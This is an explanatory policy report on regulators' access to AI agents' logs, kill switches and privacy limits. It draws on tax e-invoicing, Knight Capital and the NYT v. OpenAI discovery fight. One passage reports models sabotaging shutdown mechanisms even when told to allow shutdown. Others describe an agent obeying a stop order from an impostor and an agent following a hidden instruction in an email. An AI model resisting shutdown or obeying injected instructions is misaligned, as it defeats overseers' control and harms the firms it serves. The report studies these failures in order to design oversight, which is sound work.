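All these powers let authorities examine transactions after they happen, sometimes years later. Electronic invoicing gives authorities the data much sooner, which is particularly useful for value-added tax (VAT). A business charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it has paid on its purchases, so a buyer's deduction should match a sale that the seller has reported. With paper invoices, few authorities could compare the two on a large scale.

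In Brazil, a seller of goods signs an electronic invoice and sends it to the state tax authority, which normally has to authorise it before the goods leave. In Italy, the seller's software sends the invoice as a structured file to a government exchange system, which checks the format, required fields and tax numbers, then delivers the invoice to the buyer or rejects it. Italy has required this for most domestic invoices between businesses since 2019.

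The EU's VAT in the Digital Age directive extends the approach to trade between member states in stages:

- **April 2025:** Member states gained the right to require electronic invoices for domestic sales without special EU permission.
- **1 July 2030:** Businesses will have to use electronic invoices for most sales to businesses in other member states, and report the data to their tax authority when they issue the invoice.
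- **1 January 2035:** Countries that already had their own real-time reporting systems must have brought them into line with the EU rules.

Germany's draft tax act for 2026 includes provisions to implement the directive, according to DStV's *Referentenentwurf eines Jahressteuergesetzes 2026 (JStG 2026)* (2026).

An Italian café chain could tell its agent to pay only invoices that arrived through the exchange. A fraudster would then need a plausible tax number as well as a convincing email. But the exchange does not check whether the supplier delivered the goods or who owns the bank account on the invoice. So a tax authority can receive every invoice within minutes without learning why an agent paid one.

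### How a cash register signs a sale

Electronic invoices between businesses do not show how much a café sells to customers who pay cash. Some owners hide these sales with a program called a zapper. After closing time, the zapper deletes some of the day's cash sales, renumbers the remaining receipts and recalculates the totals, so the books appear complete. Similar programs are hidden inside the register's own software.

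Germany's answer is a certified signing device, which the law has required for electronic cash registers since 2020. A sale goes through these steps:

1. When the sale begins, the register notifies the signing device, which assigns a transaction number and records the time.
2. When the customer pays, the register sends the device the amounts at each tax rate and the method of payment.
3. The device adds the finishing time, increases a counter by one and signs the record with a secret key that the owner cannot extract.
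4. The device stores the signed record for export, and the register prints the main details and the signature on the receipt.

If the owner later changes the amount, the signature no longer matches, and if the owner deletes the sale, a number is missing. Austria also links each signed receipt to the one before it, as in a hash chain.

The device cannot sign a sale that nobody enters. An owner can pocket the cash, use a second, undeclared register or enter less than the customer paid. The German rules also did not require every business to have an electronic register, so a shop could avoid the device by using an ordinary cash drawer.

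Inspectors can catch some of this by visiting. The Fiscal Code, in the English translation provided by juris, allows officials to enter business premises without notice during working hours to check how a firm records its cash. They can view the electronic records or demand an export. An inspector can also buy a coffee, keep the receipt and look for the sale in the data.

A regulator could test an agent's log in much the same way, by sending the café chain a harmless price enquiry and then checking whether the log included the message and the agent's reply. A signing device between the agent and its tools would make it harder to delete the exchange afterwards.

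### Does access change what firms do?

Peru provides unusually good evidence because it introduced compulsory electronic invoicing in waves, starting with large firms. Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2022), in *Digitalization to improve tax compliance*, used tax records from 2010 to 2017 for about 53,000 firms, which accounted for 85% of VAT collections. They compared how firms' reports changed after their deadline with changes at firms whose deadline had not yet come. They also adjusted for each firm's own growth trend. The table shows the average changes in the first year:

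| Amount reported or paid | All firms | Small and medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable sales | +7.4% | +10.6% | +3.8% |
| Taxable purchases | +5.5% | +10.1% | +0.1%* |
| VAT owed before credits | +8.2% | +11.6% | +4.3%* |
| VAT actually paid | +5.4%* | +19.6% | −10.9% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

The effects began around the deadlines, not when the government announced them. They were larger in some industries known for evasion, and reported sales in construction rose by 24.4%. Employment rose by only 1.6%, which suggests that much of the increase came from sales firms had previously hidden, though some may have been real growth.

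The tax authority had not significantly changed its audits or yet made much use of the new data. Bellon and colleagues therefore attribute the effect largely to firms' belief that they were more likely to be caught. A regulator might similarly influence companies that use AI agents before it learns to read the agents' logs well. But firms would probably stop expecting to be caught if the regulator never acted on anything it received.

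The government did not receive the extra money immediately, because many firms reduced their payments with VAT credits they had built up from earlier purchases. By a rough estimate, the VAT that firms owed rose by 6.7% in the first year, while their total payments fell by 3.1%.

The study also provides little evidence about the worst offenders. Bellon and colleagues excluded two groups of firms that auditors had caught in fraudulent transactions, partly because they could not separate the effect of electronic invoicing from that of the audits. No more than 20% of these firms adopted the system, and many closed after learning that they would be required to use it.

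In Uganda, stricter enforcement of electronic invoicing had a much larger effect. *The Panopticon Taxman* finds that, compared with a weighted group of other firms, affected firms' reported purchases fell by 43% and the VAT they owed rose by nearly 150%. Reported purchases rose in Peru, probably because firms there had evaded tax in a different way. Ugandan firms seem to have stopped claiming deductions they could not support, while Peruvian firms began to report real purchases they had kept off the books.

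These studies measure the effect of sending invoices to the authority automatically, so they don't show whether occasional German-style access to a firm's system has a similar effect. VAT also gives buyers a reason to insist on an invoice, because they need one to claim a deduction. Agent logs lack this advantage. The café chain's supplier, for example, gains nothing if the chain's agent keeps a complete log.

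### What access costs firms

Electronic invoicing can save firms money once it is in place. Bellon and colleagues cite an estimate that small and medium firms in Peru spent $0.56 per paper invoice and $0.20 per electronic one. But only 40% to 60% of firms had adopted the system by the original deadlines, which the government extended by about a year on average. Some firms closed or stopped reporting after the announcement because they could not afford the change or feared the authority would discover their evasion.

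In Germany, firms pay for tax auditors' access to their data. When they replace their accounting software, they may have to keep the old system, or an equivalent, available for direct access for five years, which Deloitte describes as a considerable technical problem. DStV (2026) complains that firms have to supply more and more data but seldom get quicker or more certain tax decisions in return.

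HMRC accepts that outside companies may charge a lot to retrieve a firm's records, but it does not reduce its requests for that reason. It argues that doing so would be unfair to firms that store their own records and have to spend staff time on the same work. The café chain could face a similar charge if a regulator wanted logs from the company that rents it the agent.

### What would work for AI agents

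Read-only access would need few changes to work for AI agents. A regulator could search the logs on the chain's own system without being able to alter the evidence, and would not need to keep a large collection of other people's data. The German ban on remote connections would protect the system further, but inspectors would have to visit each firm, so they could not use this access to follow a fast-moving fraud across two hundred companies.

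Regulators would also benefit from having a choice of forms of access. A regulator that wanted to know whether an agent had paid a certain account could search the logs directly or have the firm do it. To rerun the agent's decision, the regulator would need a copy of the agent's inputs and access to the same version of the agent. Tax law also suggests a way to deal with missing records. If a deployer could not produce a required log, the law could make it prove that its agent had acted properly. This would be unfair to a firm whose supplier had withheld the records, unless the law also gave the firm a right to get them.

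Standard export formats would suit the regular parts of an activity log, such as the time of each tool call, the tool, the agent version, the amount of any payment, the recipient and the person who approved it. The model's inputs and reasoning are harder to standardise. One agent may write "supplier checked" after calling the supplier, and another after looking only at the name on the invoice. Software can add up a million entries in account 512 without interpreting them, but to count how many payments followed a real check of the bank details, someone has to compare what each agent wrote with what it did.

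## Who can stop a running agent, and what happens to its records?

A regulator that finds an AI agent paying a fraudster needs someone to stop the agent immediately. In trading, firms and exchanges control the kill switches, and regulators check that they work. AI agents have no equally simple switch, because several companies each run part of an agent. Stopping an agent hastily can also destroy the records needed to explain what went wrong.

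### Who holds the switch in trading

The EU regulation that prescribes trading firms' order records also requires a kill switch, a control that immediately halts an automated system or cancels its pending actions. Article 12, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order, which makes a selective stop possible. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for trading software, shows how a firm can use an algorithm's code to cancel its orders without cancelling the rest.

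*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which Britain's FCA reproduces in its handbook, lets an exchange cancel a firm's orders if the firm is technically unable to cancel them itself, if the orders are erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. The exchange can also cancel completed trades if some of its own systems malfunction.

In the US, the SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC can punish a broker whose controls are inadequate, but it does not operate the controls itself.

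### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the system that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 without deleting it, so on 1 August the setting activated it again on the missed server. Power Peg could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the rest.

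According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the system kept trading.

Knight had no procedure for halting the system and no clear guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect it. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing, but their monitoring tool gave no alerts and did not display the limits. The technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which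 activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's own records contained signs of the problem before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, its software sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC later used Knight's history of software changes to trace the failure to the missed server and the untested 2005 change. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

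Access to Knight's logs would have helped a regulator that morning only if someone had been reading them and been able to get the system disconnected. The case also suggests that staff should disconnect a dangerous system before trying to repair it.

### Why an agent is harder to stop

Knight's orders all left through one system, so disconnecting it would have ended the trading. An agent offers no such single point. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, identifies six places where somebody could interrupt one:

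| Where to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | The scaffolding may still carry out earlier instructions |
| Connections to tools | Deployer | The agent may try again or use another tool |
| The server running the scaffolding | Deployer or cloud host | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Developer | The scaffolding keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
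| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Existing export controls cover who gets chips, not how they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The cut may damage logs, and effects elsewhere remain |

If the developer cut off the café chain's agent just after it sent the €1,900 payment order, the bank would still pay. If the chain blocked the agent's access to the bank, a sub-agent with its own key could still send the money. Stopping the agent at any of the six places would not reverse a completed payment. Perez notes that the July attack on Hugging Face revealed another place to intervene, the shared storage through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages.

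An agent may also resist being shut down. Schlatter and colleagues, whom Perez cites, ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. They did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt made most models more likely to resist. These tests were artificial, and another study with more realistic scenarios found a rate of only about 16%.

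An agent can also obey a stop order from the wrong person. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A deployer therefore needs to be able to check who is ordering a stop, and to carry it out without the agent's cooperation. Revoking the agent's bank password, for example, blocks it from logging in to the bank whatever the model writes.

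### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, for cases in which an AI system was stopped. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents. Perez settled some of their disagreements himself and the rest by rules fixed in advance. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 incidents remained.

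In 972 of these, or 80%, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. Of the 241 stops, companies decided on 76, governments or regulators ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases, and an automatic technical control did so in 32.

Perez also asked why nobody had stopped the system in the other 972 cases. In 340, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

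These figures are uncertain. The two models agreed on whether and how a system had been stopped in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which they agreed and changed five. One rule also counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by default, which accounts for much of the 506. The database may also be missing stops that prevented harm without being noticed, so the true share of cases without a stop is probably below 80%.

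The study provides little evidence about agents like the café's. Perez classified 120 incidents as involving agentic systems, but he included self-driving cars and patrol robots. Someone or something stopped these systems in 32% of cases, compared with 18% for systems that did not act autonomously. Where a stop was possible but absent, 30 cases lacked a technical element and five lacked a legal one. Only six of those 30 involved software agents.

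### What AI laws say about stopping

Perez also examined forty laws, standards, company policies and other instruments on AI, and found a binding stop provision in only seven. No instrument in force covered the servers, chips or power supply, and none set out the order in which to stop an agent's parts. But the forty include 13 similar American state laws on companion chatbots and leave out laws on activities that happen to use AI, such as the law under which California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The survey therefore shows that AI-specific law contains little about stopping agents, though older laws may still provide a way to do it.

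Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. Deployers must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. Public authorities cannot operate the stop function themselves, but they can order a dangerous system off the market or have its use disabled.

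Officials have a more direct power in Korea, where the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. However, the science ministry can only recommend that companies build such a function, so an official might ask for a shutdown that the company cannot carry out.

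China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop generating illegal content when they discover it. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Under 2026 rules on human-like AI services, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. Perez found no other duty in force to preserve records during a stop, and this one would not cover an ordinary purchasing agent.

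### The proposed American kill switch

U.S. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in July 2026, and it has not become law. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down.

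The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a serious incident. The bill's definition of such an incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. Read literally, this might cover an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction in the café chain's email, though the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. The definition excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

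A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its telemetry (data collected automatically about how a system runs) and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

Preserving the model and its telemetry would help investigators rerun an incident. But the bill does not define telemetry, so it is unclear whether the term includes customers' prompts or full reasoning traces. The café chain would have no duty to preserve its own records, such as what the manager saw before approving the payment.

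A supporter of the bill quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no law now guarantees the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. DW points out that even with the bill, the government would rely on those companies to cooperate.

### Why a stop needs logs, and how it can destroy them

Someone has to notice an agent going wrong before anyone can stop it. Agents often go wrong gradually, through steps that each look reasonable. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. A regulator that received the same log a day later could use it only to explain the harm.

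Under the AI Act, the deployer decides whether a high-risk system has become risky enough to suspend, relying heavily on the provider's instructions. Direct access to logs would give a regulator its own evidence and could make a narrower stop possible. For example, if a regulator saw two hundred companies' agents paying the same fraudster, it could ask the bank to hold payments to that account while the agents continued making other purchases.

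Stopping an agent may erase the best evidence, as happened when OpenAI replaced its compromised server. Cutting the power can corrupt logs and erase the model's latest input, which may exist only in the server's memory.

Stopping one part of a system can also cause another to fail. In 2013, firefighters dealing with a locomotive fire in Quebec shut down the engine that was supplying the air brakes on a parked oil train. The brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Switching off an agent that manages a building's heating or a hospital's supplies could cause a similar problem if nobody took over its work.

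### An order of steps for stopping an agent

For the café chain's agent, these steps would halt the payments quickly and keep most of the evidence:

1. The chain confirms, through a channel the agent cannot use, that whoever ordered the stop has the authority to do so.
2. It suspends the agent's access to the bank, email and suppliers, along with that of any sub-agents. It keeps a record of which access key belonged to which agent.
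3. It asks the bank to hold any payment that has not gone out, and cancels scheduled tasks and unsent messages.
4. It pauses the server that runs the scaffolding without switching it off, then copies the server's memory, the model's latest input and the list of unfinished tasks.
5. It copies the logs to storage the agent cannot reach and sends their hash to an outside party. It also asks the developer, the cloud host and the bank to keep their own records.
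6. It shuts the server down. The developer's other customers can go on using the model.
7. It compares the agent's log with the records of the bank and the suppliers to make sure that nothing is still running.

The chain blocks the agent's access before copying any records, so preserving evidence does not give the agent more time to make payments. If an agent is halfway through a task such as moving a customer database, its operators may have to finish or reverse the task before blocking its access. If the agent is about to injure someone, they should shut everything off immediately, even if they lose evidence.

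A firm would lose much less in such an emergency if it had already been copying its logs elsewhere, as Perez recommends for essential records.

### When the stop is the mistake

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, three days after the public release of one of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored full public access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass. Businesses whose agents ran on these models lost access in the meantime, whether or not their agents posed any danger.

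A court can overturn a shutdown order that goes too far, but may not undo its effects. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government issued a second order to the same effect, and an appeals court found that this did not violate the judge's ruling. Many rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

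Waiting for a court's permission can also cause harm. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. They were the last of the main aviation regulators to do so. They lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

In the United States, a workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it. The environmental regulator, however, can issue its own emergency order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first is not practicable. This kind of emergency power suits agents better, because a judge could hardly have heard both sides in the 45 minutes that Knight's system was trading.

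The AI Kill Switch Act would likewise let the government act first. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for switching the system back on. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users and expire after a short period unless the authority shows a fresh need. They would also specify who could certify that it was safe to resume. A company challenging such an order would need the logs as much as the regulator would, to show the court what its agent had been doing.

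A short delay for certain actions would make some shutdowns unnecessary. Perez proposes that the law require some transfers to be held before they become final and some deleted files to stay recoverable for a time. The café chain's €1,000 limit already works this way. If the bank had also held first payments to new accounts for a day, the chain would have had time to call its supplier. The same hold would have delayed a genuine invoice by one day.

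## How far do privacy and confidentiality limit access?

The café chain's agent had to read the chain's inbox to find the oat-milk invoice, and its log may contain a copy of every email it opened. A regulator investigating the €1,900 payment could obtain all of those emails. European and American law both limit such access but don't prohibit it. Under both, the regulator mostly has to know what it is looking for, which is difficult when nobody yet knows what went wrong.

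### What an agent's log reveals

Suppose the model's input that night included these items:

| Item in the log | What it reveals | Whose information |
|---|---|---|
| A barista's email asking to swap a shift | She has an appointment at a cancer clinic | An employee who has never used the agent |
| A customer's complaint about a muffin | An allergic reaction, with a name and phone number | A member of the public |
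| A reply from the chain's lawyer | Advice on dismissing a manager | The chain and the manager |
| A message from a wholesaler's website | The chain's password | The chain |
| The agent's standing instructions | The most it may pay for a crate of oat milk | The chain |

An agent's log takes in free text from anyone who writes to the firm, so it can include personal details such as the barista's illness. The barista and the customer had no setting they could have changed to keep their emails out. By contrast, the EU's form for trading orders has 63 fields, none of which would record an illness, and a tax ledger has little more than names, dates and amounts.

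The reasoning trace can contain information that nobody supplied. The model might write that the barista is probably too ill to work in December. Even a wrong guess about her health could harm her if her employer read it.

An agent that works for one person collects even more. Somebody might ask it about a lump, then have it book a doctor's appointment and pay the bill. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists files, credentials, memories, searches and payment information among the things people entrust to the company. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also said its chat logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords.

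### The GDPR and the duty to log

Under the three most relevant principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and keep the data no longer than necessary. An investigator would prefer the organisation to collect more and keep it longer, because evidence of a slow attack may look irrelevant at first.

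When the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, firms will be able to justify keeping logs as a legal duty. The café chain has no such duty for its purchasing agent, so it would normally have to show that its interest in the logs outweighs the interests of the people recorded in them. That is easy for a record of payments, since preventing fraud is a legitimate interest, but much harder for a permanent copy of the inbox.

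The AI Act does not fully settle the conflict either, because its six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. A sensible compromise would keep times, tool names and amounts for years, and the full text for only a few weeks unless somebody reports a problem. The drawback is that the model's inputs, which investigators need to replay what the agent did, would be among the first records deleted.

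The GDPR also limits what authorities may ask for. Under recital 31, requests should be reasoned and occasional, and should not cover an entire filing system. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. In 2022 it considered a Latvian tax office's request that an online marketplace supply details of car advertisements, including sellers' phone numbers, every month with no end date. The Court did not forbid this, but it required the tax office to show that it needed the data for a specific purpose, and for no longer than was strictly necessary.

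A search of many firms' logs for one suspicious account number could probably meet this test, but a permanent login that let officials read anything probably could not.

### Can the law make firms store everyone's data?

The Court of Justice has been much stricter about laws that make companies store data on the whole population. An EU directive of 2006 required phone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, and to keep the records for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down the directive because it covered people with no connection to any crime, set no objective limits on access, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. The Court treated the storage itself as an interference with privacy, even if no official looked at the data.

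Member states tried to keep similar laws of their own, and the Court worked out its position in a series of cases:

- ***Tele2 Sverige* (2016):** The Court rejected general storage under national laws too, but allowed targeted storage to fight serious crime.
- ***La Quadrature du Net* (2020):** A state facing a serious threat to national security may order general storage for a limited time. Authorities may also order companies to preserve data they already have, known as a "quick freeze".
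- ***SpaceNet* (2022):** Germany had cut storage to ten weeks, and to four weeks for location data. The Court found that even this could reveal too much about people's lives.
- ***La Quadrature du Net II* (2024):** France could require general storage of internet addresses to pursue online piracy, provided that companies kept them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about a person's life.

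Most of these rulings interpret a directive on electronic communications, and a café chain that deploys an agent is not a communications provider. A logging duty for agents would also be narrower if it covered only high-risk uses and left the logs with the firms. For both reasons, the AI Act's present rules are probably compatible with the rulings.

But *Digital Rights Ireland* rests directly on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies to every EU law. In 2022 the Court used similar reasoning against the five-year storage of all airline passengers' records. Agent logs are also more revealing than the phone records in these cases, because they contain what people wrote. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, so no public benefit could justify it.

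A law that made every agent keep all its records and let an authority search them all would therefore be very hard to defend in Europe. Removing the text of messages would help but might not be enough, since the law struck down in *Digital Rights Ireland* did not cover content. A "quick freeze", which orders a firm to preserve its records after an incident, would be much safer legally, but it would save only what the firm had not yet deleted.

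### Two tax inspections before the human rights court

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on inspections that resemble a regulator's search of a company's logs. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax auditors demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared. The companies objected that the server also held employees' private emails and the other firms' data. They handed over a backup tape, which stayed in a sealed envelope while the authorities considered their complaint.

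The Court found no violation, by five votes to two. It accepted that the auditors needed the whole copy, since otherwise the companies would have decided what was relevant. No judge had approved the demand in advance, but the companies had received notice of the audit, could complain before the auditors opened the tape and could be present when they did. The auditors also had to return or destroy any irrelevant material.

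Italy lost a similar case, *Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy*, in February 2025. Officials had entered business premises and examined, copied or seized accounts, invoices and other documents, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025). Italian law gave them a general power to do this but set no specific conditions for authorising an inspection. The firms also had no effective remedy against an unlawful inspection, before or after it took place, according to Law and Pluralism's summary of the ruling, *Italgomme Pneumatici s.r.l. and Others v. Italy*.

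Norway's auditors asked for at least as much data as Italy's, so the amount does not explain the different outcomes. Norway's law limited the auditors' power, and the companies could challenge its use. The European Court of Human Rights' *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025) calls on Italy to adopt rules on when officials may inspect, along with safeguards and effective judicial review.

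The Court applied the same reasoning to eight more applications in December 2025 (Law and Pluralism, *Agrisud 2014 s.r.l. semplificata and Others. v. Italy*). In early 2026 it also found that Italian tax officials had violated the right to privacy by accessing people's bank data, according to Data Protection Report's *Tax authorities' access to individuals' banking data* (2026). The officials did not have to enter anyone's premises, which makes the case closer to a remote search of an agent's logs.

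A European law on direct access could allow a regulator to copy a whole log without a judge's prior approval, at least from a business. The law would have to specify when the regulator could do so and give the firm an effective way to object. These conditions are harder to meet with a continuous feed, because the regulator would already have the data by the time the firm objected.

### What the US Constitution would allow

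American courts treat a duty to keep records more leniently than a power to read them. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep copies of customers' cheques and report cash transactions above $10,000, and the Supreme Court upheld both duties in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Court held that keeping the copies was not a search, because officials still needed a subpoena or other legal process to see them. It found the reporting duty reasonable given its limited scope, but Justice Lewis Powell warned that extending it significantly would raise harder questions, since people's transactions can reveal their activities and beliefs.

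A related rule, the required-records doctrine, stops a business owner from withholding certain records on the ground that they are incriminating. It applies only if the law requires the records for regulation rather than to catch criminals, the business would normally keep records of that kind, and the records have a public character. The doctrine matters mainly to people who run a business in their own name, because American law gives companies no right against self-incrimination.

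In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Los Angeles law requiring hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court did not question the requirement that hotels record guests' details and keep them for 90 days. Police inspections of such records are administrative searches, which do not require evidence of a crime, but the owner must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The police could guard the register in the meantime to prevent tampering.

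Closely regulated industries are an exception. Officials can inspect them without a warrant if the inspections serve a substantial public interest, are necessary for the regulation to work, and follow rules that limit the inspectors' discretion. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although they need licences and must follow many rules.

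In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge blocked a city law before it took effect. The law would have required home-rental platforms to report every month on all their hosts in the city, with names, addresses and income from each listing. The judge found that collecting so much data without suspicion of particular hosts, or any chance to object first, was probably an unreasonable search. The city later settled for narrower reports. The decision is a trial court's preliminary ruling and does not bind other judges, but of the three cases it is the closest to a continuous feed of agents' logs.

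| Rule on agent logs | Likely result in the US | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Every company must log its agents' payments | Probably valid | *California Bankers* |
| Companies must report agents' payments above a high threshold | Probably valid | *California Bankers* |
| Officials may search a company's logs at any time, with penalties for refusal | Probably invalid for ordinary businesses | *Patel* |
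| Companies must send complete logs every night | Probably invalid | *Airbnb* |

Congress could fix the third rule by letting a company challenge each demand before a judge. The regulator could order the company to freeze its logs and submit a hash of them while the judge decided, instead of posting an officer to guard them like the hotel register. Congress might also try to make AI development a closely regulated industry, with licences and routine inspections. This would be more plausible for the few companies that train the most powerful models than for every café that uses an AI purchasing agent.

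The people in the logs may have weaker rights than the companies. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional protection for records they had shared with their bank. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a person's phone location history because it can reveal so much about a person's life. A log of someone's medical questions and emails seems at least as revealing, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on such logs.

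### The fight over OpenAI's stored chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers joined it. They wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, which led to the most detailed court dispute so far over access to an AI company's logs.

In January 2025 the judge handling the evidence, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not committed to doing so. Wang (2025), in *Order*, therefore directed it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it. The duty to save new chats ended that September. By then, OpenAI had spent more than four months keeping conversations that many users thought were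 gone.

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then asked for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million. OpenAI picked out these chats from storage and began removing personal details. In October 2025 it offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. The publishers wanted all 20 million, and Wang agreed with them.

OpenAI (2025) made several objections:

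- Removing names does not make a chat about someone's finances or immigration status any less private.
- The users had no part in the case and no opportunity to object.
- By the publishers' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were relevant. In a sample of 20 million, that would be between 200 and 1,200.
- For the rest, the publishers could use automatic labels showing what kind of task each chat involved, without reading it.
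- Wang had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure.

District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of stored chats, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use what remained. Chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could still matter because OpenAI's defence depended on how people generally used ChatGPT. Stein also rejected a comparison with secret wiretaps because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI (quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, 2026) and nobody disputed that OpenAI stored them lawfully.

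OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing irrelevant chats. But OpenAI had redacted so much from the logs that Wang called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo them with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

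The publishers now say that OpenAI misled them about what it could search. OpenAI had told the court that it compressed old chats before storing them, so it would have to unpack billions of them to find every mention of the Times. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that an OpenAI engineer's testimony contradicted this, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). The publishers also allege that OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats before the lawsuit and used it internally, as Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. In early November the court had still not ruled on whether the wider case needed a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

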